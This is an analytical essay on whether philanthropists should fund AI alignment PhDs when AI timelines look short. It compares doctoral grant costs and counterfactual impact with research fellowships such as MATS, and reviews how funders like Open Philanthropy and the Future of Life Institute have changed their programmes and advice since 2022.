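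Funders could have saved the money and spent it in 2030, but they couldn't have bought five years of training that nobody had received. This is the best argument for continuing to fund some PhDs when most people expect AI soon. The shortage would probably be milder than the example suggests, because universities would have kept training machine learning researchers at public expense, and some of those researchers could switch to alignment. One of Gleave's readers suggested recruiting more people who already have PhDs into AI safety, which would fill part of the gap in a year or two.

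The usual reply is that resources matter most if AI comes soon, while the field is still small. If AI takes fifteen years, governments and companies will probably spend far more on alignment, and the field will have time to correct its mistakes. So an extra researcher in 2028 could be worth several in 2038.

This reply justifies spending less on PhDs, but not spending nothing. Funders aim to do the most good on average, so hedging has no value for its own sake. Spreading money still makes sense because of diminishing returns. Funding the ten best candidates for doctoral grants may be a better use of money than funding the two-hundredth candidate for a fellowship.

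Suppose that fellowships help only if AI comes early, that PhDs help only if it comes late, and that within each program, every doubling of spending adds the same amount of value. Each program's best share of the budget is then proportional to the probability of its scenario times the value of a doubling. If AI has a 70% chance of coming early and a doubling is worth the same in both programs, 70% of the budget should go to fellowships. If a doubling is worth three times as much for fellowships, their share rises to seven eighths, or about 88%, because 0.7 × 3 is seven times 0.3.

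The remaining 12% is probably too high for a philanthropist. Former fellows will still be useful if AI comes late, which reduces the need for PhDs. More importantly, the calculation covers all funders' spending. Universities and governments already pay for most PhDs, but few of them pay for alignment fellowships. If they are already training enough people who could lead alignment research in 2035, a philanthropist who wants the field to spread its bets should put nearly everything into fellowships. If almost all of those students work on other topics, funding alignment PhDs would fill a gap.

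### When AI does much of the research

A PhD that starts in 2027 is useful preparation only if people still have something to contribute in 2033. AI was already writing most of Google DeepMind's production code in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. But the following month, in an interview covered by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains.

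The 88% figure is weak evidence about research. A person who spends two minutes correcting an AI's plan counts the same as one who writes half the code. The figure also doesn't show who decided the experiment was worth running, which is the part of the job a PhD is supposed to teach.

One view, shared by most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed, is that AI will make this judgement more valuable. Suppose a research lead spends one day a week choosing and assessing projects, and four days carrying them out. If AI takes over those four days, the same person can direct five times as many projects, and a bad choice wastes five times as much work. Employers have started to look for people who have this judgement and can also manage AI. The AI Security Institute requires applicants to be able to supervise AI agents and check their work, and wants its research scientists to have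 good research taste.

The opposite view is that research taste matters mainly because experiments are slow. If AI agents can test an idea overnight, a researcher with poor judgement can try ten ideas and keep the one that works. Computing costs will limit this, particularly for students, and no quick experiment can show whether a method will still work on a much more capable model. But AI may learn to judge that too, and the AI Futures Project's forecast of a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 implies that this will happen soon.

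Both views could be right at different times. Good judgement would become more valuable while AI can carry out research but not direct it, then lose most of its value once AI can do both. How much a student benefits depends heavily on how long the first period lasts. If it lasts from 2027 to 2029, only people who are already research leads will benefit, and a student who enrols now will miss it. If it lasts until 2040, a student who graduates in 2033 will be one of the most useful people in the field.

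Alignment may need human judgement for longer than other research does. If a company wants to know whether its AI is trustworthy, it can't rely only on safety research by the same AI. Somebody has to look for flaws in that research, even if the AI is faster at everything else. The AI Security Institute wants research scientists who can "poke holes in safety claims", and that skill should keep its value for as long as people decide which systems to release. But the work might need only a few dozen very good people, and they would have to follow arguments by systems that may be cleverer than they are.

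AI could also shorten the time it takes to develop good judgement. A PhD student who once needed five years to finish ten projects might now finish them in eighteen months, learning both from the results and from a supervisor's predictions. If judgement comes mostly from seeing many ideas succeed or fail, two years with a good supervisor could soon teach as much as five did before. That would strengthen the case for funding good supervision, but for less than five years.

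## What a doctoral grant costs and what it changes

Five years of supervised training is expensive, and money spent on it can't go to fellows or salaries. The best public evidence on the price comes from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large philanthropic funder that ran a doctoral grant called the Open Phil AI Fellowship.

### The price of a full PhD

The totals below come from Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019) and its announcements of the 2021 and 2022 classes.

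| Class | Total | Recipients | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2,325,000 | 8 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | $2,300,000 | 10 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | $1,000,000 | 4 | $250,000 |
| 2022 | $1,840,000 | 11 | $167,000 |

Open Philanthropy gave the number of 2021 recipients as four but then profiled five. If five is right, the average that year was $200,000.

None of these averages is the price of a whole PhD. According to Rutgers GradFund's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, recipients got a $40,000 stipend, $10,000 in research support and their tuition and fees each year, up to the fifth year of the degree. The stipend and research support alone would come to $250,000 over five years. The 2022 average is far below that, partly because some students were well into their degrees, such as Gleave, who was in the fifth year of a PhD at Berkeley. Another reason is that the Future of Life Institute paid half the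 cost for five of the eleven. Counting those five as half a grant each raises the 2022 average to about $216,000.

The full cost of a PhD can be roughly estimated from the 2019 class. Open Philanthropy said how far along four of the eight students were: one was about to start, one was in the first year and two were in the second. Counting from that autumn, those four had an average of 3.75 years left until the end of their fifth year. If the other four were similar, each student cost about $77,500 a year, or about $388,000 for a full five years. That leaves $27,500 a year for tuition and fees, which is plausible.

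Stipends don't seem to have risen much since. The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, whose last deadline was in November 2025, also offered $40,000 a year in the US, UK and Canada, plus five years of tuition and a $10,000 research fund.

British PhDs are much cheaper. At UKRI's minimum rates, fees and a stipend outside London come to about £27,000 a year, or £108,000 (roughly $142,000) for four years, though overseas students usually pay higher fees. Partial grants cost even less. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact, offers up to $40,000 a year for up to three years, according to *PhD Fellowship, Cooperative AI* (2026). The grant doesn't cover tuition, but students can use it as a full scholarship or to top up what a university pays.

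### What the same money buys elsewhere

When MATS was raising money for its 2026 programmes, Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. The programme lasts only twelve weeks, so that is about $177,000 per year of research, more than twice the cost of a year of an American PhD.

The average cost per fellow may be higher than the cost of adding one more. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025. That would be $104,000 for each of the roughly 200 fellows MATS was supporting each year, but some of the money probably paid for six- to twelve-month extensions and for the following year's programmes. The $40,800 figure may also be out of date, because computing is becoming a larger expense. MATS offers technical fellows in its winter 2027 programme up to $16,000 a month for it.

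About $20 million of those donations came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Coefficient Giving's grants. That is more than 2.5 times what Open Philanthropy committed to all four classes of PhD students in the table.

The cost of a year of independent research depends on who does it. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, which supports individuals and new projects, typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000. Its predecessor, the Long-Term Future Fund, made 327 grants averaging about $37,000 between January 2022 and April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). Many of these grants did not fund a full year of research, so a better guide is the Future of Life Institute's grant for researchers who have finished a PhD. University at Albany's *The Vtalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety* lists a stipend of $80,000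 a year, plus $10,000 for research expenses.

Salaries at alignment nonprofits vary too much for one figure to represent them, so the $250,000 a year in the table is an assumption. It covers a researcher's pay, benefits and share of overheads.

| Option | Cost per year of research | What $388,000 buys |
|---|---|---|
| American PhD, fully funded | $78,000 | One student for five years |
| British PhD at UKRI rates | $36,000 | Two or three students for four years each |
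| Additional MATS fellow | $177,000 | Nine fellows for twelve weeks each |
| Independent researcher on a postdoc's stipend | $90,000 | A little over four years |
| Nonprofit researcher (assumed cost) | $250,000 | About a year and a half |

A PhD student looks inexpensive by this measure, partly because the university pays the supervisor. But if an American student's classes take up a total of one year, each year of research costs $97,000. The research may also have little to do with alignment. Open Philanthropy gave its recipients a broad mandate, and one 2019 recipient was working on scaling neural networks towards trillions of parameters.

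A more serious problem is that the table credits the funder with everything the student does, including what the student would have done without the grant.

### Three students

Most computer science PhD students in America are already funded, so a grant rarely leads to a PhD that wouldn't have happened otherwise. The five students Open Philanthropy profiled in 2021 were all at Berkeley, Stanford or MIT, and four had already enrolled. Few would have dropped out for lack of money.

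A grant can still change what happens during the degree. A student with funding can approach a professor who has no money to spare, turn down a project unrelated to alignment, or stop teaching. Open Philanthropy also wanted to build a community and planned gatherings where recipients could meet researchers with the same interests. These gatherings might influence a student's choice of topic more than the stipend does.

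Suppose three people would make equally good use of a grant, and transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving within five years. If its chance of arriving in any year, given that it hasn't already, stays constant, someone who starts direct work now can expect about 7.2 years of it before transformative AI arrives. Suppose also that work during the PhD is worth half as much as direct work, and work afterwards is worth one and a half times as much. With a grant, each of the three can then expect to produce the equivalent of 7.2 years of direct work, with 1.8 during the PhD and 5.4 after it.

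Without the grant, one student would still have enrolled, but on an assistantship that left half as much time for alignment. Another had no other way to pay for a PhD and would have taken a software job outside the field. A third would have joined an alignment team.

| Student | Output without the grant | Output with the grant | Gain | Cost per year gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would have enrolled anyway | 6.3 years | 7.2 years | 0.9 years | $430,000 |
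| Could not have enrolled | 0 | 7.2 years | 7.2 years | $54,000 |
| Drawn away from a safety job | 7.2 years | 7.2 years | 0 | No gain at any price |

So the same grant can be excellent or worthless, depending on what the student would otherwise have done. The third result depends heavily on how much the PhD improves the student's later work. If that work is worth twice as much as direct work, instead of one and a half times as much, the field gains 1.8 years. If it's worth only 1.2 times as much, the field loses about a year of work, at a cost to the funder of $388,000.

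A funder usually can't tell what a student would have done without the grant. If 70% of recipients would have enrolled anyway, 20% could not have, and 10% would have taken a safety job, the average grant gains about 2.1 years, at a cost of $187,000 per year gained. The 20% account for about 70% of that gain, so finding more students who couldn't enroll without a grant matters more than choosing slightly better researchers.

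The first row may understate the grant's benefit, because the grant also frees the assistantship the student would otherwise have held. Alignment gains a whole student if the supervisor uses it to take on a second alignment student, but nothing more if the department gives it to someone who works on computer graphics. Before making the grant, a funder could ask the supervisor which will happen.

A funder could also ask applicants to send their university's funding offer. The Future of Life Institute partly addressed this by limiting grants for existing PhD students to those who wouldn't otherwise have funding for AI existential safety research, but its wording set no such condition for students who had yet to start. If a funder pays only for students without an offer, however, departments that know this have a reason not to make offers to students who could win the grant.

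For someone who would have enrolled anyway, a top-up is often better value. If $15,000 a year is enough to replace a teaching job or free the student from an unrelated project, it would buy the first student's 0.9 years at a rate of about $83,000 per year instead of $430,000.

### Whether public cuts have changed the answer

Private grants achieve more when universities have less money, and American universities have been admitting fewer doctoral students. The University of Pennsylvania cut doctoral admissions by 20% in 2025, citing threats to federal research funding (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Penn cut doctoral student admissions by 20%*, 2025). Across 55 major research universities, doctoral admissions were 15% lower for autumn 2026 than for autumn 2025, the second substantial fall in a row (Miller and Smith, *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs,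 Innovations*, 2026).

Miller and Smith blame declining and unpredictable federal funding. They work for the Association of American Universities, which lobbies for that funding, so they have an interest in this explanation. Weaker demand from abroad may also have contributed, since international applications fell by 21%. But universities admitted fewer domestic students even though domestic applications rose by 3%, which suggests money was a large part of the problem.

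These figures cover all subjects, and the contraction in computer science is smaller than the headlines suggest. Even after the fall in 2025, new enrolments were 17.8% above their 2020 level and the total number of students reached a record, according to the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*. The association expects the smaller intake to reduce the number of new PhDs in the early 2030s.

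The cuts matter most where a department needs guaranteed funding before it can admit anyone. Miller and Smith say that some universities now let departments admit new students only if they know they have enough federal or other funding. In such a department, a doctoral grant could create a place that wouldn't otherwise exist. Peter Stone, who runs the school of computing at the University of Texas at Austin, still competes for federal grants but is already increasingly pursuing private funding, according to The Wall Street Journal (2026).

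The cuts have probably raised the counterfactual effect of doctoral grants, though by less than the 15% figure might suggest, because departments turn away their weakest applicants first and the people a funder most wants to support would usually still get in. If the share of recipients who could not otherwise have enrolled rose from 20% to 30%, and the share who would have enrolled anyway fell to 60%, the cost per year gained would drop from $187,000 to about $143,000. That saving depends on the funder finding the students who could not otherwise enroll.

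Funding current students may be a better opportunity. Miller and Smith describe students who lost their funding when an agency ended a grant. These students had to abandon their thesis topic, find another adviser or delay graduation by more than a year. For about $78,000, a funder could let a student who has already done two years of alignment research continue it instead of switching to a topic that still has funding.

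### An argument for scholarships

An anonymous forum post argues for alignment scholarships on the grounds that funders have already supported some young researchers, including doctoral students at Oxford, the Open Phil recipients and a few people working independently. The writer thinks that PhD students interested in AI safety aren't much weaker on average than these groups, and so are worth funding too. Students with their own funding could also negotiate for the best supervisor, the best university and the most freedom.

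The writer answers several objections to the proposal. Scholarships are expensive, but seem as effective as other recent projects. Reading roughly 100 applications takes time, but not much compared with the research three students might do in five years. There may be few excellent candidates who still need funding, but the proposal is for at most three scholarships a year. Some funders would rather pay supervisors and let them choose the students, but an interested student is one of the best ways to draw a professor to a new topic. Scholarships could cause political friction with the rest of the AI field, but a funder could avoid this by choosing students whose topics connect to mainstream research.

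The hardest objection is adverse selection. If universities fund the best candidates, those who still need money will tend to be weaker. The writer would require admission to a top-10 university to address this. But top American departments nearly always fund the students they admit, so this rule would select the people who need a scholarship least. The rule makes more sense in countries where a strong student may be admitted without funding.

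Commenters on the post pointed out other weaknesses. One said that good candidates rarely go without funding, and that even funded students usually have to work on something that excites their supervisor. Another pointed out that existing funds could already pay for a handful of PhDs, and asked whether anyone had told those funds that money was the only obstacle. If such requests are rare, there is little need for a new scholarship, although students may not apply for money they've never heard of.

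An Open Philanthropy employee also disputed the comparison, because most of the Open Phil recipients were not early-career safety researchers and a large group can be much weaker than its best members. The post's writer then set those recipients aside and argued that safety students at universities ranked 10th to 30th were comparable to the remaining groups. This may be true, but it supports scholarships only if the earlier grants to those groups were good value, which the post doesn't establish.

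### A model that favours people who can start now

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, commissioned models to estimate how much safety research different programmes produce per dollar. The unit is a "quality-adjusted research year", which is a year of work done now by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness (making AI models hard to fool). Work by less productive people or on less relevant topics counts for less.

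Research also loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, so research done five years from now is worth 33% as much as research done today, and research done ten years from now is worth 11%. The main reason is that new research fields often grow exponentially at first, so someone who joins when there are three researchers can influence the field far more than someone who joins when there are 300. The chance that AI arrives first is a smaller factor.

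The Center thought 30% a year was plausible too, and that short timelines would push the rate up. If the student does no useful work during the degree, adding the 20% discount to a half-life of five years raises the break-even multiplier from 2 to about 6. Someone who thinks the most useful safety research will need more advanced AI would reject the discount, or even give later research more weight.

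The models include two examples of direct funding. In one, paying a talented research scientist for one year costs $500,000 and yields 84 quality-adjusted years. In the other, paying a talented PhD student for five years costs $250,000 and yields 8.7. The scientist produces almost five times as much per dollar. Both yields are high because the examples assume each person is ten times as able as the average machine learning researcher, and that the money moves them from an irrelevant topic to one ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness.

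The student does badly in the model mostly because the Center valued an hour of a PhD student's work at a tenth of a scientist's. If the right figure were a half, the two would come out about equal. The Center described most of its assumptions as first-pass guesses, and a tenth seems low given students like Burns, whose second-year paper other researchers took up and corrected. On the other hand, $250,000 is an optimistic price for an American PhD.

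More importantly, the student's total leaves out everything the student does after graduating, which is the main reason to train research leads. Elsewhere in the same model, an average PhD graduate counts as about two thirds of a scientist, because a few become professors, who count as ten scientists each. If the grant led to even one extra year of work at that value on the same topic after graduation, that year would be worth more than the entire degree, even after the discount.

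The model shows that doctoral grants are poor value as a way to buy research during the degree if students are as unproductive as the Center guessed, but it doesn't show that the grants are poor value overall. It also gives a funder who needs results soon a good reason to prefer students who are already close to doing their best work.

### How to structure the grant

A funder that supports PhDs must also decide how long to commit. A long commitment gives students more security but makes it harder for the funder to respond if its AI timelines change.

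| Design | Largest commitment at one time | Student's security | Funder's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years promised at once | $388,000 | High | It can't redirect the money if timelines shorten or the student changes topic |
| Yearly renewal | $78,000 | Low | It may lose good applicants to safer offers |
| Last two years only | $155,000 | High, but starts late | It may pay for a degree that would have continued anyway |
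| Five years, and money continues for a time after leaving | $388,000 | Highest | It may pay people who leave and do little |

The Future of Life Institute has used two of these designs. It promised PhD students five years of support with a possible extension, while its postdoc grants last three years and depend on satisfactory progress each year, according to Research Connect's *Applications Open for 2026 Vitalik Buterin PhD and Postdoctoral Fellowships*. The difference makes sense because a PhD student who loses funding may have to give up the degree, while a postdoc can look for another job.

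With yearly renewal, a funder that changes its mind after two years keeps about $233,000. But students know the money could stop, so sensible ones would stay close to a professor's funded project and avoid ideas that might show nothing by the next review. The grant would then give them much less freedom than a funder would expect for the price. Yearly renewal also wouldn't help a department that needs five years of guaranteed money before it can admit someone, so it works worst for the students for whom a grant makes the most difference.

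Funding only the last two years of a PhD avoids much of the uncertainty. The student has already published something, the university has paid for the classes, and the research will appear before most of the dates that worry people with short timelines. But most students at this stage already have a salary or stipend, so the grant has a large effect only if it supports someone whose funding has ended or lets a student drop an unrelated project and spend two years on alignment.

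A student can more easily quit for more useful work if the funder keeps paying the stipend after they leave. Six months of stipend would cost $20,000, less than the funder would save on tuition in a year. The student could use the time to start independent research or look for a job at a nonprofit. The funder would need to agree in advance on what counts as alignment work, and the money wouldn't solve a foreign student's visa problem.

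By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's terms discourage one kind of job. Recipients must agree to donate half of their gross pay, including half of any stock options, if they join a company such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI within two years of completing the fellowship. The rule covers safety teams too, because the institute believes that working for a company that is racing to build AGI and isn't pushing for strong binding regulation does more harm than good. A funder that agrees may want the same rule, but one that thinks Burns did useful work at OpenAI should avoid it, because it penalizes one of the main ways students turn their training into alignment research.

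A rolling guarantee would be a reasonable compromise. The funder could promise the student at least eighteen months' notice before the money ends, which would limit its commitment to about $116,000 at any time. The department could agree in writing to offer a teaching assistantship after that. A student given notice in the third year would have time to finish a paper and look for other work, and the funder would not have to bet in 2027 on what the field will need in 2032.

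## How funders and career advisers have changed their guidance since 2022

Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute each ran a prominent doctoral grant for students working on the risks of advanced AI. Together they supported 14 new students in 2022 and two in 2025, and neither is taking applications this autumn. Over the same years, research fellowships grew quickly and 80,000 Hours moved most of its effort to AI. Shorter timelines would explain all these changes, although neither funder has given them as its reason. The advice to students has changed less than one might expect.

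### What 80,000 Hours told students

In its 2017 profile, 80,000 Hours called machine learning one of the best PhDs for people with a quantitative background who wanted to do good. It argued that few people understood a very important technology, and that graduates could fall back on well-paid jobs (the median machine learning engineer earned $150,000 a year). It also said that research jobs in academia or industry required a PhD, and warned that anyone who dropped out would lose most of the degree's value.

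In 2021, 80,000 Hours still described a machine learning PhD at a good school as usually the first step towards technical safety research. It said that engineers didn't need a PhD and that researchers could sometimes get in without one, but that academic centres and DeepMind, which had a large share of the best research jobs, would probably require one. One reader suggested that 80,000 Hours say more about the opportunity cost of starting a PhD, given plausible timelines.

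80,000 Hours rewrote its advice in 2023. It still thought that aspiring research leads should do a PhD by default, but said that many technical roles didn't require one and that working as an engineer was often better preparation for research contributors. Its 2017 advice had treated dropping out as one of the main risks of a PhD, but by 2023 it saw dropping out as a reason not to worry about timelines, since a student who learned that AI was close could leave fairly easily. The newer view makes sense if the benefit of a PhD comes mostly from the research and training rather than the degree.

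By 2023, 80,000 Hours had become less keen on PhDs, mainly because employers had become less strict about requiring them. Under the heading "Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend (much) on timelines", it made arguments similar to Lawsen's.

That passage was still on the 80,000 Hours website in August 2026. The article had been edited in the meantime, since it now mentions the UK's AI Security Institute, which took that name in 2025. But the passage still describes transformative AI as plausible "by the end of the 2030s". When 80,000 Hours announced in 2025 that it would concentrate on AI, it said AGI was plausible by 2030.

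80,000 Hours didn't mention PhDs in its 2025 announcement. It suggested that people ask whether their plans matched their timelines, and whether they should shorten their "impact-payoff horizons", meaning how long they wait before their work makes a difference. It also promised to keep old articles online. Someone there admitted to a critic that the website didn't fully reflect how urgent they thought AI had become. The fact that the 2023 passage is still online is therefore weak evidence that 80,000 Hours would write the same thing today.

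The two pieces of advice conflict less than they seem to. 80,000 Hours didn't give a half-life in 2023, but suppose a reader used 15 years. If they would do no useful work during a five-year PhD, the break-even multiplier would be 1.26. With a half-life of five years, it would be 2. A PhD that suits someone much better than the jobs open to them could reach either multiplier, so the claim that fit matters more than timelines holds even if the forecast changes quite a lot. It doesn't hold under the shortest forecasts of 2026, which would require a multiplier of about 20.

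A student can also follow both pieces of advice by choosing a PhD in which they would publish useful alignment research in the second year. Spending two years on classes and a professor's unrelated project would delay that research.

### Switching within three months

Matt Beard, an adviser at 80,000 Hours, gives advice that sounds much harder to reconcile with a five-year degree. In a guide that Qureshi (2026) recommends to 80,000 Hours podcast listeners, he argues that efficient, driven people from many backgrounds can move into AI safety within three months. He advises them to read the basic material, try small projects, talk to people in the field, publish some work, and apply for jobs and research fellowships.

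But Beard's advice is about entering the field in any role, including operations, communications and policy. He notes that research-heavy roles need more specialised knowledge, and that people without relevant experience may first have to spend a year in a job elsewhere. An experienced software engineer who followed this advice could be useful by the spring, but a 21-year-old who wants to run a research team would probably end up on a research fellowship, with most of their training still to come.

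The evidence for three months is also thin. Beard says almost everyone he advised who found work in AI safety had followed these steps, but that doesn't show how many people followed them and didn't find work. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, warns that many of these jobs have a lot of applicants for each opening.

80,000 Hours' advice conflicts for recent graduates who could do a PhD or start working now. In 2023, it told them not to worry about the delay. In 2025, it told them to consider aiming for results sooner, and its advisers now emphasise how fast people can switch. A graduate who reads only the newer material could easily conclude that PhDs are a mistake, although 80,000 Hours doesn't appear to have said so.

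### Todd's three scenarios

Todd gave more detailed advice about timelines in May 2026, in an interview that Qureshi conducted for 80,000 Hours. He described three scenarios:

- **Short:** AI companies automate AI research within a couple of years, and AGI follows between 2028 and 2030.
- **Medium:** Bottlenecks, such as slower growth in computing power, delay automated AI research until the early 2030s.
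- **Long:** Computing becomes too expensive to keep scaling up, and progress stalls, potentially for several decades.

Some people argue for acting as if timelines are short, because the world would then be least prepared and each person's work would matter most. Todd thinks this ignores how much people can improve. Someone who has spent ten years rising through a government might help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. A person's ability to help grows over time while the value of extra help falls, and people should aim for the point where the two balance. The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* summarises this as asking when your impact will peak rather than when AGI will arrive.

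Todd concludes that most young people should plan for the medium scenario. People who are already established have less to gain from further training and can concentrate on the short one.

This seems like a weak argument for PhDs because the dates don't fit very well. In the medium scenario, AI may already be doing most AI research by 2033, when a typical American student who starts in 2027 will graduate. A student on a four-year European PhD would graduate in 2031 and has a better chance of finishing in time. Todd's example has the same problem, since someone who joins a government now won't have ten years of experience until 2036. The medium scenario leaves perhaps four to seven years for preparation, so the gain would probably be much smaller than a factor of 10 or 100.

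Todd's argument works better for a PhD in which the student improves quickly and can leave before finishing. If most of the improvement comes in the first three years, a student could make those gains by 2030, then take a job in the medium scenario or finish the degree in the long one.

### Applying without deciding

In *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, published in late 2024, Bilal Chughtai argued that junior safety researchers without firm plans should apply even if they weren't sure they wanted a PhD. He based this on application deadlines rather than a prediction of how useful a PhD would be. Someone who applied that December could wait until September 2025 to decide, while someone who didn't apply couldn't start until September 2026, even if they decided sooner that they wanted to.

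Chughtai had himself applied a year earlier while unsure about a PhD. He got several good offers and gradually became more convinced, though he said he might still not go. He estimated that applying would take a few days to a few weeks and cost about $80 per university. One reader got estimates of roughly 40 to 60 hours per application from two chatbots. Others thought that was far too high, and one had applied in two weeks and received an offer.

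Suppose an application takes two weeks of work. The applicant has a 30% chance of a good offer and a 20% chance of later deciding that a PhD is their best option. If these are independent, the applicant has a 6% chance of using the offer. The PhD would have to be worth about 33 weeks of work more than the next best option for the application to break even. That isn't much if the alternative is an unfunded year of independent research, but it could be a lot for someone with a good job.

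Short timelines weaken the argument for applying less than the argument for enrolling, because applying takes two weeks rather than five years and the applicant will have several more months of evidence about AI progress before deciding whether to enroll. Chughtai, like Nanda, thinks students should leave if something better comes up, but he warns that leaving may upset a supervisor and make professors warier of other safety students.

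Chughtai's advice was mainly for people who had finished a programme such as MATS and didn't know what to do next. In 2021, 80,000 Hours had described plenty of funding and a shortage of people able to use it. By late 2024, Chughtai thought money for independent research had become much harder to get. So the growth of research fellowships may have increased demand for PhDs by producing more people with some research experience and no job.

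A funder can support this approach very cheaply. The Future of Life Institute offered to refund its short-listed candidates' application fees for up to five PhD programmes, which would come to about $400 per candidate at the fee Chughtai cites.

### The end of the Open Phil AI Fellowship

Open Philanthropy's list of Open Phil AI Fellowship classes, still online in November 2025, includes five classes that received $8.71 million in total. The first, in 2018, received $1,245,000. The 2022 class was almost certainly the last, since the list has none after it.

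The Future of Life Institute continued for longer, but on a small scale. Five students had support from both funders in 2022, and the last column of the table counts each of them only once.

| Class | Open Phil AI Fellowship | Future of Life Institute | Different students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 11 | 8 | 14 |
| 2023 | None | 3 | 3 |
| 2024 | None | 2 | 2 |
| 2025 | None | 2 | 2 |

Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published a reason for ending the programme. When it announced the 2022 class, it wrote about supporting promising researchers and building a community, and gave no hint that this class would be the last.

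Financial pressure is one possible reason the programme ended. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy paused its longtermist funding, which pays for work meant to improve the long-run future. Longterm Wiki attributes the pause to the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a fall in Meta's share price. Open Philanthropy had called for applications for the previous class in October 2021 and made the awards in April 2022. On the same schedule, it would have been choosing a 2023 class when the pause began. Apart from the timing, nothing public connects the pause to the end of the programme.

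Another possibility is that Open Philanthropy came to doubt that the grants changed much. In its October 2021 call, it welcomed students who already had funding. But the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, says in *Career development and transition funding* that it wants to support graduate study for people who can't find enough money elsewhere, or whose existing funding restricts their research or makes them teach. It may turn down promising applicants who have equivalent support.

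A funder worried about its counterfactual effect would make this change whatever its timelines. However, the newer rules overlapped with the older ones. The career programme was already supporting individuals in 2020 and paid for a Cambridge PhD in late 2021, while the Open Phil AI Fellowship was still running. Coefficient Giving may just have decided that it didn't need two ways to fund PhD students.

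### What PhD students could apply for in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving's career funding was still open in July 2026 to people in any country and at any career stage. It sets no maximum number of grants and aims to review applications within six weeks. A student who loses an assistantship in February can apply straight away instead of waiting for a yearly competition.

Coefficient Giving's first example of someone its programme might support is a final-year undergraduate who wants to do a master's or PhD in machine learning to work on AI risk. This suggests that Coefficient Giving hasn't decided new PhDs would finish too late to help, though it may not have reconsidered the example recently.

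The funder also profiles four past recipients. One used the money for a master's in machine learning and now works at the AI Security Institute. Two used it for a few months of study or career change. The fourth is doing a PhD in law and AI at Cambridge and says he would probably have to take other work to pay for it without the grant. None of the four was doing a technical PhD, but a few success stories aren't enough to tell how the funder divides its money.

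The Future of Life Institute accepted PhD applications until 21 November 2025. It has since announced in *Fellowships* that it won't accept any in autumn 2026, because it is "taking a pause to reflect on the program and reassess its direction". It hasn't said whether or when it will start again.

The institute didn't mention timelines when it explained the pause, which also covers its three-year grants for postdocs, who can do useful research immediately. If its only worry were that PhDs take too long, it would have had little reason to pause those grants. It may be more worried about where recipients go afterwards, since its terms already discourage them from joining AI companies, but it hasn't said that this is what it is reassessing.

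The institute says it is immensely proud of its recipients, and it does not describe the programme as a failure. One recipient, Zhijing Jin, is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. She was already a PhD student when she received the grant in 2022, so she became a professor much sooner than a student funded from the first year would. The institute lists 11 safety papers under her group's name. Her career is a good example of how one grant can add to field capacity, and of the advantage of funding people partway through their degrees.

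The Cooperative AI Foundation took applications until 16 November 2025 for grants starting in 2026. The student's research has to concern how AI systems interact or cooperate. *PhD Fellowship, Cooperative AI (2026)* lists up to $40,000 a year, a conference budget, a computing budget and, where possible, early access to the latest models. The computing budget and model access would help with some of the biggest practical problems of doing alignment research at a university.

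EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund, which succeeded the Long-Term Future Fund, also supports individuals. A grant of $150,000, the top of its usual range, would pay for about two years of an American PhD or all of a four-year British one.

Public funders still pay for far more PhDs than any of these philanthropists do. The recent cuts to doctoral places in Britain and America affect all subjects, so AI timelines can't be the main cause. Britain's public centres for doctoral training admit groups of students to work on a shared theme. A reader of Chughtai's post recommended five that cover AI, including one in "Safe and Trusted AI" at King's College London, and put their acceptance rate at about 10%.

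### The growth of research fellowships

Research fellowships now offer more places, while these doctoral programmes have shrunk. MATS's first four programmes had about 39 fellows each, and it made roughly three times that many offers for a single programme in 2026. Anthropic's programme has also grown quickly.

OpenAI also opened applications this year for a fellowship for external AI safety researchers. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*, the first programme runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, remotely or from an office in Berkeley. OpenAI puts research ability ahead of credentials and expects each fellow to produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset. Fellows don't get access to the company's internal systems.

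Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research* gives the stipend as $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month in computing credits. Over the whole programme, which lasts less than five months, that comes to about $79,000 in pay and $71,000 in credits, or $150,000 in total. The same amount could fund an American PhD student for nearly two years, though the credits probably cost OpenAI less than their face value.

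Anthropic's programme is similarly expensive. Granted AI puts the computing alone at roughly $60,000 for each fellow. Four months of stipend adds about $67,000.

The companies have reasons unrelated to timelines for spending this money. Granted AI reports that more than 40% of Anthropic's first group later joined the company full-time. Any firm short of good researchers would value a four-month trial that produced so many hires. Particle.news links OpenAI's programme to criticism of the company for dissolving some of its safety teams. Answering that criticism would be a motive even if OpenAI expected AGI in 2050.

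Philanthropic spending has moved in the same direction. In March 2023, when it might otherwise have been choosing a new class of PhD students, Open Philanthropy gave $239,000 towards a summer research fellowship for academics, according to Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2023)*. That is less than the average PhD student in its 2019 class received. By 2025, its support for MATS in a single year was more than twice its total commitment to all five classes of PhD students.

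This strongly suggests that the funder now sees research fellowships as a better use of its money, but it doesn't show why. Fellowships produce results sooner, and they also lack the public funding that PhDs have, which would be a reason to prefer fellowships even if AI were thirty years away.

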